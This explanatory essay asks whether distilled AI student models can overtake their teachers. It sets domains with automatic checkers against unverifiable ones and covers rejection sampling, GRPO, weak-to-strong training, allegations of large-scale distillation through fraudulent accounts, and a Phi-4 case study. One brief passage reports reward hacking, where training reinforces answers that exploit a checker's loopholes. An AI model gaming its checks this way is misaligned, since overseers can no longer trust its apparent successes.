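# Verifiable and unverifiable domains as a limit on AI student models overtaking their teachers

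## Teachers, students and automatic checkers

Distillation trains one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. The usual aim is a student that is smaller or cheaper to run and quickly learns some of what its teacher took far longer to learn. Students often remain weaker than their teachers, but some have surpassed them in mathematics, science questions and programming, where a computer program or an answer key can usually show whether an attempt is right. It is much less clear whether students can also surpass their teachers in fiction, legal advice or scientific judgment, where no such convenient check exists.

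### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain a hundred thousand or more, and then picks one. So a developer can collect either the teacher's text or the probabilities the teacher assigned while writing it.

With text alone, the developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, saves the answers and trains the student on the pairs. This is supervised fine-tuning: a model that has already learned language from a huge body of writing goes through a further round of training on examples of the behavior its developer wants. For each token in the teacher's answer, the training program computes how probable the student found that token, then adjusts the student's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make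 it more probable. Write q for the student's probability, given the prompt and the answer so far, and y for the teacher's actual token at step t. The program tries to minimize

text loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ)

With access to the teacher's own probabilities, p, the program can compare the two models across the whole vocabulary at every step, with v standing for each possible token in turn:

probability loss = −Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) log q(v)

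Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The largest city in Australia is" and gives Sydney 70 percent and Melbourne 28. A student that learns from the teacher's text sees one word, probably "Sydney," and would need many samples to discover that Melbourne was a serious candidate, while a student that learns from the probabilities sees this immediately. Text is a noisier training signal, but the text loss, averaged over many samples from the teacher, equals the probability loss, so both students are trained toward the same predictions.

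A company can easily get probabilities when it distills its own model or one whose weights anyone can download. Commercial services generally return text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few leading tokens, so outsiders work mostly from text, though they may not need much of it. Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers described a typical project in a November 2024 paper, one of the documents Reuters used for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and further trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages.

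### Followers, and the allegations against Chinese developers

A follower is a developer that trains on the outputs of other companies' stronger models, or is accused of doing so. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the method is attractive because a Chinese team can put a hard, expensive question to an American model once and train on the answer as often as it likes. US restrictions on chip sales make that saving more valuable. This practice, called distillation, is not illegal, and AI companies routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. But OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

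The dispute is over the scale and concealment of distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google reported attacks on their own models the same month, according to Lawfare. Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had conducted nearly 29 million more exchanges.

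By September the counts were several times larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven labs, five of which account for about 190 million exchanges between March and July: over 151 million for Alibaba, 23 million for Moonshot, 12.1 million for DeepSeek, 3.4 million for Zhipu and 400,000 for Xiaomi. Alibaba's total overlaps with its June total, so adding the two would count some exchanges twice. The NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory that month naming six Chinese companies. The agencies said the companies had taken billions of tokens since at least late 2024, MeriTalk reported. China's commerce ministry replied that the American accusations had no basis in fact or in law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

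The Reuters review is better evidence that the practice is widespread than Anthropic's own exchange counts, because much of the material it covered comes from the developers themselves. It drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures, job notices and government documents. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, a US think tank concerned about the practice, describes the February and June figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified. An exchange is also not the same as a training example, since some of DeepSeek's requests, by Anthropic's account, had Claude grade answers.

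A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, and also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. As SCSP concedes, benchmark scores alone can't settle the dispute, because the gap can narrow in the same way whether the follower copied the leader or made its own advances.

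### Three checkers

What students in mathematics and code can have, besides a teacher, is a checker. The term covers anything that accepts, rejects or scores an attempt without the teacher having to solve the task. (Many papers say "verifier.")

The simplest automatic checker is an answer key. For a competition problem whose answer is a whole number, a few lines of code can compare the student's final answer with the key in a fraction of a second. The comparison ignores the reasoning, so a student that guessed, or made two errors that canceled out, gets full marks. Someone also has to have solved the problem beforehand, so a key works for training on old problems but is useless for unsolved ones. Yegon Kim, in *rethinking verifiability*, separates tasks like this, where checking depends on privileged information, from tasks that carry their own tests.

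Programmers use test suites, collections of small programs that run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. For a sorting function, one test might supply 3, 1, 2 and check that the result is 1, 2, 3; another might supply an empty list. The suite accepts any code that passes its tests, including solutions the test writer would never have thought of and code that breaks on inputs the tests don't cover.

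A proof assistant is stricter. Lean, the one used most often in AI work, is a programming language in which a mathematician can state a theorem precisely enough for a computer to process. The proof is also written formally, and a small core program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results already proved. The check is the same whether a professor wrote the proof or a model produced it on its thousandth guess. The kernel can't confirm that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, so a valid proof of the wrong theorem will pass.

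Cunningham noted in *LLM verification* (2025) that mathematicians already check model-written proofs with Lean, and programmers check model-written code with tests. He predicted that such checking would spread to the rest of knowledge work, with language models certifying that a document is accurate, consistent, original and readable. These models could check nearly everything, but they would make errors of their own, possibly the same ones the teacher makes.

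### Verifier's law

The best-known argument for why checkers matter so much comes from the AI researcher Jason Wei's 2025 post, *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. Wei starts by observing that many tasks are far easier to check than to do. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but only moments to verify. A site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to build, but any layperson can quickly see whether it works. Other tasks, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years.

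Wei derives from this what he calls verifier's law, which states that the ease of training AI to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is." He gives five conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at the same time, the results track real quality closely, and the check can rank solutions by degree. Wei allows that averaging many pass-or-fail results can serve the same purpose as ranking by degree. The conditions matter because a neural network improves through small adjustments. When they hold, a developer can make a great many adjustments, each based on a lot of information about what worked.

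His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the ones that score well. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 unit hexagons. A program can confirm that a proposed packing fits and measure the outer hexagon, so every attempt gets an exact score, and nobody needs to know the best answer in advance. Checkers can also be useful outside the training process. John D. Cook, a consultant, points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) that an unreliable generator is acceptable if checking its work is much easier than doing it. For example, one can guess the solution to a differential equation by any method, then check it by substituting it into the equation.

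I would not rely on the word "proportional," if only because nobody has a unit for measuring verifiability. Wei's main historical evidence is also weaker than it looks. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones meet his first four conditions.

But a benchmark that failed them would have struggled to become popular, as he says. The record therefore shows that AI can solve checkable tasks, but it shows little about other tasks because few people measured AI's performance on them.

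A more basic objection is that verification is not, in general, easier than generation. The intuition that it is comes largely from NP, a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are, roughly, easy to check. Even if checking is easier than solving within NP, that is little evidence about problems outside it. For example, it is trivial to write a program that halts (eventually stops running), such as one that prints "hello". But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it halts, so verification is impossible in the general case.

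The usual reply is that nobody has to accept arbitrary programs. A customer who wants a program that halts can accept only those that obviously do or that come with a readable proof. This works well when the supplier is cooperative, but less well when the supplier is searching for anything that will pass the check. A student in training is in effect doing that, because training reinforces any attempt the checker accepts, good or bad. The reply answers the objection to Wei's argument for tasks where developers can demand checkable answers, but it doesn't make uncheckable tasks checkable. In software security, for example, a demonstration can prove that a program has a hole but not that it has none left. A strict checker also rejects good work that it can't follow.

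### From verifiable to unverifiable

Verifiability is a matter of degree. It depends mostly on four properties of the available check: how much of the task it covers, how often it passes bad work or fails good work, how long it takes and how much it costs. Six tasks illustrate the range, though their placements are rough judgments.

| Task | What the check covers | Error rate | Delay | Cost per attempt |
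|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem stated in Lean | The whole formal statement | Close to zero | Seconds to minutes | Very low |
| Solving a competition problem with a numerical answer | The final answer, not the reasoning | Low: lucky guesses, mistakes in the key | Under a second | Very low, once a key exists |
| Fixing a bug in a large program | The behavior that the tests exercise | Moderate: untested cases, sound fixes that fail a narrow test | Seconds to hours | Low, once tests exist |
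| Writing a legal memo | The points on a grader's list | Moderate to high: experts disagree | Minutes for a model, hours for a lawyer | Low for a model, high for a lawyer |
| Recommending a diet | Health itself, if a trial runs long enough | Moderate: people differ and drop out | Years | Very high |
| Writing a literary short story | No agreed part of it | No agreed standard to measure it against | Hours, or decades for a reputation | A reader's time |

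Lean proofs and competition problems belong to verifiable domains, where most tasks have a fast, reliable checker that takes few resources to run. Literary fiction is an unverifiable domain because its quality is a matter of judgment and readers have no agreed way to check it. The bug fix and the legal memo belong to partially verifiable domains. The diet does too, but for a different reason. A long trial measures the outcome that matters, but no developer can wait years for each of a million training signals.

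Wei stresses that work done up front, such as writing an answer key or a thorough test suite, can make a task much easier to check. This work helps most where people already agree on what they are looking for.

### When a student has passed its teacher

The claim under test is that a student can overtake its teacher only where a good checker exists. Official statements tend to be blunter. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in April 2026 that foreign actors who distill American models can't replicate the originals' full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). That could be true of a student model overall even if it beats its teacher at algebra.

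A fair comparison requires a known teacher. If a developer mixes outputs from several models, or won't disclose where its data came from, there is no particular score to beat. Even when the teacher is known, as o1 was in the Shanghai project, the student brings abilities from its earlier training, so a win alone doesn't show what caused it.

Both models also have to take the same test, with the same questions, tools, scoring and number of attempts. The number of attempts matters because researchers report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct; pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a student has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent try, its chance of solving it at least once in four tries is 1 − 0.6⁴, or about 87 percent. Comparing that with a teacher's 70 percent on a single try makes the student look better, even though the teacher is well ahead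 when each gets one try.

In unverifiable domains, the lack of an automatic checker makes it hard both to train a student model and to detect whether it has overtaken its teacher. If no student is known to write better fiction than its teacher, there may be no such student, or nobody may have a reliable way to tell. The closest thing to a fair test is a panel of competent readers who judge both models' work on the same prompts without knowing which model wrote which piece.

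## Why copying stops near the teacher and checking can go further

A student that copies everything its teacher writes cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, because matching either kind lowers the loss. If the teacher solves 40 percent of a set of problems, a perfect copy also solves 40 percent and repeats each of the teacher's mistakes about as often as the teacher makes them.

Adding more teachers doesn't necessarily let a student beat the best of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) considered a student with unlimited data, drawn equally from several experts. The student fits that data best by averaging the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's. The proof covers only students that draw their answers at random from the probabilities they have learned.

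In practice, students copy imperfectly and often finish a little below the teacher. In *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to train a student with 1.7 billion weights from a teacher with 4 billion. In this method, the student writes the answers and the teacher supplies its probability for each token the student chose. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the teacher averaged 46.4 percent and the student 42.7 percent.

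Closer imitation can even make a student worse. A teacher might start a geometry problem with a clever substitution that the student can't carry through, and the student would do better with its own slower method. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that if the student, finishing alone, tends to succeed less often from the steps the teacher prefers, then a small move toward the teacher's preferences lowers the student's success rate.

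### What a checker adds

The simplest way to use a checker is rejection sampling. The developer has the teacher write several answers to each problem, discards those the checker rejects and trains the student on the rest. How much this helps depends on how often the teacher is right and how well the checker separates good answers from bad ones.

Suppose a share g of the teacher's answers are good, and the checker accepts a good answer with probability a and a bad one with probability b. Of all the answers, a share g × a are good and kept, and a share (1 − g) × b are bad and kept. Dividing one by the other gives

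odds that a kept answer is good = g/(1 − g) × a/b

The first term is the odds before checking, and a/b is the accept ratio.

If a teacher is right 40 percent of the time, 1,000 of its answers will include 400 good ones and 600 bad ones. A checker that accepts 95 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones keeps 380 good and 60 bad, so 86 percent of the training set is good. A checker that accepts 60 percent of good answers and 40 percent of bad ones keeps 240 of each, so half of the training set is good. The table also gives the results for a teacher that is right only 5 percent of the time.

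| Checker | Accept ratio | Good share of kept answers, teacher right 40% of the time | Good share of kept answers, teacher right 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 40% | 5% |
| Accepts 60% of good, 40% of bad | 1.5 | 50% | 7% |
| Accepts 95% of good, 10% of bad | 9.5 | 86% | 33% |
| Perfect | Unlimited | 100% | 100% |

Weak checkers fail on the problems the teacher is worst at, which are also the ones where a developer most needs a checker. The checker with a ratio of 9.5 does reasonably well on the easier problems, but on the hard ones it produces a training set that is two-thirds wrong. To get a set that is 90 percent right, a developer needs an accept ratio of 13.5 when the teacher is right 40 percent of the time and 171 when it is right 5 percent of the time. An answer key or a proof assistant can reach a ratio of 171, but a human or a model grading essays would have to accept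 almost no bad ones to do so.

With a perfect checker, a weak teacher only needs more attempts to find a correct answer. A teacher that is right on 40 percent of tries solves about 98 percent of problems at least once in eight independent tries (1 − 0.6⁸). At 5 percent, it needs about 80 tries to do as well. A student trained on the answers that pass may learn to solve on its first attempt problems that the teacher solves only once in several tries. Microsoft's Phi-4, which beat its teacher GPT-4o on some tests, was trained partly on answers filtered this way.

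The 98 percent figure depends on the teacher having the same 40 percent chance on every problem. At the other extreme, a teacher might always solve four problems in ten and never solve the other six. Its average score would be the same, but eight tries would solve no more problems than one, and filtering would give the student only solutions to problems the teacher could solve on its first try. Real teachers fall somewhere in between, and filtering helps most on problems that the teacher sometimes gets right.

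### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not depend on the teacher's text. The student writes its own attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses with eight attempts per question.

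The student first writes a group of eight answers to the same question. The checker gives each a score of 1 or 0. The training program then works out how each answer compares with the rest of its group:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The program then adjusts the student's weights to make every token in the right answers more probable and every token in the wrong ones less probable, in proportion to the advantage. If only one answer were right, its advantage would be +2.65, so a right answer has more effect on the weights when right answers are rare.

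Training with a checker doesn't require anyone to write model answers. A correct solution earns the same score whether or not the teacher would have thought of it, so the teacher's ability doesn't limit what the student can discover. But the score is a crude signal, because every token in a right answer gets the same credit, including a false step that happened to do no harm. And if the checker has a loophole, training reinforces answers that exploit it (reward hacking, a recurring problem in software engineering).

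The student learns nothing from a question when all eight attempts fail, because every score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens when all eight succeed. A student with a 5 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt fails all eight about 66 percent of the time, and one with a 1 percent chance does so about 92 percent of the time.

A teacher's examples are most useful here. If copying first raises the student's chance of success from 1 percent to 20 percent, the share of groups in which all eight attempts fail drops from 92 percent to 17 percent. The student then succeeds often enough that training with the checker can improve it further. Nvidia trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra this way, first by having it copy DeepSeek-R1 and then with reinforcement learning.

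An experiment by Chen and colleagues fits this account. They trained two students with the same teacher, which averaged 65.2 percent on six mathematics benchmarks, and gave each method the same number of training answers. The smaller student began at 13.4 percent. On-policy distillation raised it to 31.1 percent, and GRPO only to 24.5. The larger student began at 52.4 percent, and distillation raised it to 53.1 and GRPO to 57.3. So checking beat copying only for the student that already succeeded often. Two students are a small sample, and neither passed the teacher's average with any method tested.

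Training can also combine the teacher's corrections with the checker's results at every step. Xu and colleagues kept the teacher's token-by-token corrections but gave more weight to those that encouraged tokens in right answers or discouraged tokens in wrong ones. Their 1.7-billion-weight student scored 46.2 percent, up from 42.7 with plain copying and almost level with the teacher's 46.4. When they shuffled the checked outcomes among answers, much of the benefit disappeared, which is good evidence that it came from the checking.

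### Can a model supply its own checker?

Outside mathematics and code, a developer often has no answer key, and the obvious substitute is a model that grades answers. Whether this works depends on the generation-verification gap, the extent to which judging an answer is easier than producing one. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned that idea into a number:

gap = accuracy of the answers kept − accuracy of all answers

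For a problem that a model sometimes gets right, the gap is positive exactly when the accept ratio is above 1. Song and colleagues had models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families write 128 answers to each question and then grade their own work.

The gain from filtering varied widely by task. On trivia, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41.5 percent of the time, and filtering added only 0.3 percentage points. If all the answers are treated as one pool, that is an accept ratio of about 1.01, barely better than filtering at random. A model that never learned a fact cannot recognize it either. On small sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8 percent to 25.8 percent, an accept ratio of about 3.6.

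But smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing on sudoku, even though its solutions are, in theory, much easier to check than to find. So it is risky to infer from the nature of a task that a particular model can check answers to it.

Two other findings show limits on how far a self-graded student can improve. When Song and colleagues paired different models, a stronger grader widened the gap and a stronger writer narrowed it, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot. A model grader's accept ratio can therefore fall as the student improves, which doesn't happen with Lean's kernel. When they repeated the cycle of writing, grading and retraining, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. The models became more accurate on a single try but less likely to find the right answer at least once in many tries, because they had settled on one answer to each question, sometimes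 a wrong one.

Combining graders helps somewhat. If two graders make mistakes independently, their accept ratios multiply, so two with a ratio of 9.5 act like one with a ratio of about 90. Song and colleagues tried this by keeping only answers that passed three self-grading methods, all using the same model. For the largest Qwen2 model on grade-school mathematics, the gain rose modestly, from 2.5 points with the best single method to 3.7.

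#### Why a detour through a judge helps

A judge, or reward model, learned from data can't contain any information that wasn't in the data, so it's unclear why a developer would use it to train a student instead of training the student on the data directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that the two methods give the same result under ideal conditions, where the student and the reward model can represent the same set of judgments and training always finds the best fit.

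Swamy and colleagues found that training a student through a reward model worked better than training it directly on the same preference data. They used pairs of summaries for which people had recorded a preference. The direct method made the preferred summaries more probable. For the indirect method, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, had the student write 25 new summaries of each text, and trained the student to favor the summary the reward model ranked highest over the one it ranked lowest. With GPT-4o as the judge, the indirect method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

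They attribute this to good summaries being easier to recognize than to write. A model can therefore learn to judge summaries from fewer examples than it needs to learn to write them, and training against that judge limits the search to ways of writing that a simple judge would rate highly. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the student picked summaries about as well as one the student's size.

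They also predicted that the advantage would vanish on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tested this twice. In the first test, summaries were only two words long, which makes writing about as simple as judging, and the advantage shrank to about one point. In the second, summaries were scored by their overlap with a human-written reference summary, and the advantage disappeared. Judging by that score requires knowing the reference, and anyone who knows it can copy it out.

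This evidence comes from a single kind of task and from small models, but it is relevant well beyond mathematics because summaries have no answer key and a learned judge still helped. However, the student learned to write summaries that the judge scores highly. If the recorded preferences miss something important about a good summary, nothing in the procedure will correct the omission.

#### A proof that checking beats copying

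*Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods without assuming that checking is easier than solving. In its setup, a copying student sees n correct solutions from an expert. A checking student instead sees n attempts by its own starting model, along with their scores. Each student may write up to H tokens per problem, and the score rewards reaching the right answer early. For example, if H is 10,000, a student that reaches the right answer after 3,000 tokens earns about 7,000 points.

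They then bound how far each student can fall short of the best expert:

shortfall from copying: at least on the order of H/√n, in the worst case

shortfall with a checker: at most on the order of H/n

When H and n are both 10,000, those expressions equal 100 and 1, ignoring constants and slowly growing factors. If a developer increases H and n together, the copying student's shortfall grows while the checking student's stays roughly level.

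The result assumes two things about the starting model. Its solutions to a given problem must vary considerably in token length, which makes an expert of the same kind hard to copy. It must also have a reasonable chance of producing attempts clearly better than its average, or the checker has nothing to select. Setlur and colleagues found both properties in the models they examined. In their mathematics tests, a simple method that sampled many answers and used a checker to choose among them outperformed S1, a 32-billion-weight model trained by copying, across a range of token budgets.

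The "best expert" in the theorem is the best one whose solutions are reasonably close to what the starting model might have written. A frontier teacher may be far outside that range. The proof gives a reason to expect that checking wastes less of a student's potential than copying does, but it doesn't establish that the student will overtake a much stronger teacher.

### Passing a teacher without a checker

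Students can sometimes beat their teachers without a checker. The two best-known demonstrations, from 2023 and 2024, used models that are weak by current standards, but the mechanisms still apply.

One way a student can outperform the teacher it copies is by averaging out the teacher's mistakes. Suppose a teacher picks the best chess move 40 percent of the time and otherwise makes one of a dozen different blunders, each with a 5 percent chance. A student that has learned these probabilities and always plays the most probable move will play the best move every time. Developers control how strongly a model favors the most probable option with a setting called temperature. At temperature 1, the model samples from its learned probabilities unchanged, and near zero it almost always takes the most probable option. Low temperature in effect takes a vote among everyone who contributed to the training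 data, which filters out mistakes that are scattered across many options.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training small models on the moves of human chess games from the website Lichess, without telling them the rules or the players' ratings. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature close to zero, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at around a 1500 rating, well above anyone in their training data. At temperature 1 the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts.

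The 1500 model did not surpass the players it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 is roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the gap between 1500 and 2000. A 1500 player is weaker mostly because they lack knowledge that a stronger player has. Consistent with this, the moves in the 1500 data varied less from player to player. Zhang and colleagues also caution that their result shows only the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

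When a distilled student has only one teacher, the developer can get much the same benefit without a student by lowering the teacher's temperature or taking a vote among several of its answers. A low-temperature student that beats the teacher only when the teacher runs at a high temperature therefore fails the fair test. Averaging is more valuable with several teachers whose mistakes differ, because the student can then beat each teacher even at its best settings.

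In a newer study, Xu and colleagues also trained a student of the same size as its teacher. With on-policy distillation alone, the student averaged 48.4 percent to the teacher's 46.4 and beat it on all seven benchmarks. Adding checked outcomes raised the same student's average to 50.8. Their distillation method pushes a student toward its teacher's most probable answers, which could have an effect similar to lowering the temperature. The student's earlier training may also have helped. Xu and colleagues tested neither explanation, and the 48.4 figure comes from a single training run. Still, a small win over a teacher in mathematics is not enough to show that a checker was responsible.

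#### Weak teachers and strong students

The other mechanism depends on what the student already knows. In 2023 OpenAI researchers wanted to know whether people could supervise models more capable than themselves, and studied it by having weak models supervise strong ones. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, first trained a small model on correct labels, then had it label new examples, mistakes included, and trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained the large model on correct labels as well. They measured success as

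share of gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher scores 60 percent, its student 70 and a student with correct labels 80, the student has recovered half the gap.

The students almost always beat their teachers, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a text, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was at the level of GPT-2. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the teacher's, raised this to nearly 80 percent. On chess puzzles, students recovered close to none of the gap with the weakest teachers and more than 40 percent when teacher and student were closer in ability. On predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered about 10 percent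 of the gap and almost never more than 20 percent.

The student in these experiments gets its abilities from its original training, not from the teacher. It already learned what sentiment is from a large amount of text, and even unreliable labels are enough to indicate what the developer wants. This makes the weak result on human preferences discouraging for unverifiable domains, since that task was the closest to judging good writing or advice. But the result comes from only one dataset, and the dataset's own labels are noisy.

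The theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) finds that weak-to-strong training works best when the weak teacher is fairly accurate on new examples and its confidence matches how often it is right. It also finds that the student should stop training before it fits the teacher's labels too closely. For some kinds of prediction, and only under further assumptions, the paper proves that the student beats its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

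### Errors the teacher makes every time

Neither averaging nor a strong student reliably removes a systematic error, which is one the teacher keeps making in the same way. Suppose the teacher gives the right answer to some problem 40 percent of the time, one particular wrong answer 45 percent of the time, and scattered wrong answers the other 15 percent. A student that samples from these probabilities will be right 40 percent of the time, while one that takes the most probable answer will be wrong every time. More data from the same teacher makes this worse, because the student becomes surer which answer is most common. More teachers help only if they don't share the mistake, and models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes.

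A strong student can resist a teacher's error if its earlier training favors a different answer, and Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes. But consistent mistakes are the easiest to learn. If a teacher always labels the longer of two answers as better, the student can fit the labels perfectly with that simple rule. In the experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have been copying some of the errors. When the teacher was much weaker, the student's true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training examples once. Stopping at peak accuracy would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels, which a developer could already use as a checker.

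A checker can catch a teacher's systematic errors because it judges answers against something independent of the teacher, such as an answer key, a test or the rules of logic. It loses this advantage if it makes the same errors. For example, a grader might accept 60 percent of right answers but 90 percent of wrong ones, because the wrong ones contain a popular misconception that the grader also treats as correct. Its accept ratio would be 0.67, and if the teacher's answers were 40 percent right before filtering, only 31 percent of those left in the training set would be right.

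## Phi-4 and GPT-4o, training on filtered answers

Microsoft released Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, in December 2024. Much of its training text came from a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, yet Phi-4 beat GPT-4o on two well-known tests of mathematics and science. Microsoft's *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier Phi models as largely distilling GPT-4 and Phi-4 as going "beyond distillation." Newer models passed Phi-4 long ago, but it is still a useful case because Microsoft named the teacher, described the filtering and scored both models on the same tests.

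### How Microsoft filtered the answers

The developers started from "seeds," existing material that a model could turn into exercises. These were passages from web pages, books and code, and questions from websites, forums and datasets. According to *Phi-4 Beats Models Five Times Its Size*, GPT-4o rewrote the passages as exercises, discussions and reasoning tasks, then criticized and revised its own drafts.

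Many of the questions had no reliable answer, so the developers used a model to generate several answers to each one. They discarded a question as too easy if all the answers agreed, and as too hard or too ambiguous if the answers were entirely inconsistent. For the rest, they used the most common answer as the key for rejection sampling. If a question drew the answers 12, 12, 12, 15 and 9, for example, they would keep only solutions that ended in 12.

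An answer key made by voting is weaker than one written by a mathematician, because voting removes only mistakes that vary from one answer to the next. Part of Phi-4's success may therefore come from averaging out errors, which doesn't require an independent checker.

The developers had a better check for code, because they could run generated programs against tests. They also had a model write instructions that an existing piece of code might have answered, then write new code from those instructions. They kept the example only if the new code closely matched the original.

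After the main training, Phi-4's developers used two rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. The first round used about 250,000 pairs, most of which differed by a single token. To find them, the developers stopped a solution partway, had the model finish it many times and counted the successes using an answer key or a test suite. If a solution succeeds 70 percent of the time when the next word is "multiply" and 20 percent when it is "divide," those two words become a pair, and the model learns to prefer the first.

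The second round used about 850,000 pairs of full responses from GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4. In this round the teacher, GPT-4o, also scored the responses for accuracy, style and detail.

### Two wins in thirteen tests

Abdin and colleagues compared the models on 13 tests. Phi-4 won two, practically tied one and lost ten. The table gives eight of them.

| Test | What it measures | Phi-4 | GPT-4o |
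|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 80.4 | 74.6 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 56.1 | 50.6 |
| ArenaHard | Open-ended chat, with a model as judge | 75.4 | 75.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions on many subjects | 84.8 | 88.1 |
| HumanEval | Short programs, scored by running tests | 82.6 | 90.6 |
| MGSM | Grade-school mathematics in several languages | 80.6 | 90.4 |
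| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 63.0 | 84.8 |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 3.0 | 39.4 |

Scores from outside Microsoft show a similar pattern. In Epoch AI's *Phi-4*, the student scores higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o on the hardest MATH problems (65 percent to 50) and on GPQA (56 to 48), but lower on MMLU (85 to 88). Both models score 129 on Epoch's index, which combines many tests.

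Phi-4 already scored 77.1 on MATH, above its teacher, GPT-4o, before it trained on any preference pairs. On GPQA it was still behind at 47.3, and the two rounds of pairs raised it to 56.1. When the developers skipped the first round and used only the pairs GPT-4o had graded, Phi-4 still reached 52.4. Its lead over GPT-4o of under two points could be chance, but it suggests that a teacher's grading can help a student match it, even on questions the teacher often gets wrong.

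The tie on ArenaHard is harder to interpret. Phi-4 rose from 56.7 to 75.4 over the two rounds, and the developers found the second round especially useful for this test. But a GPT-4 model judges ArenaHard, and GPT-4o graded the second-round pairs. Phi-4 may have learned to write better answers, or only answers that GPT-4 models rate highly.

### Why the checker was not enough

Having a checker was not sufficient for Phi-4 to beat GPT-4o on code and instruction-following. Tests can score a short program, and a simple script can tell whether a response has at least 400 words or avoids commas, but Phi-4 still lost by 8 points on HumanEval, which tests code, and by almost 22 on IFEval, which tests instruction-following.

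The developers explain Phi-4's IFEval result by saying that their synthetic data did not emphasize strict instruction-following. A checker was available, but they made little use of it. They don't explain the code result. One possible reason is that GPT-4o already solved about 90 percent of the HumanEval problems, which left few mistakes to filter out. Code also made up only about 15 percent of the first-round pairs. Even in mathematics, Phi-4 lost by 10 points on MGSM, whose problems are easy but come in several languages. Microsoft describes Phi-4 as primarily an English model.

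Phi-4 did worst on SimpleQA, even though that benchmark has a good answer key. One question asks how many more votes one candidate won than another in the 1906 Bodmin by-election. A model that has learned the rules of algebra can reason to a correct solution, which a checker can then select, but it can't reason its way to a vote count it hasn't retained. If one guess in a thousand happens to match the key, training on that guess teaches the student only that number and doesn't help it answer questions about other by-elections. The developer could train on the key directly, but the key would then be supplying facts instead of checking answers, and the student would learn only those facts.

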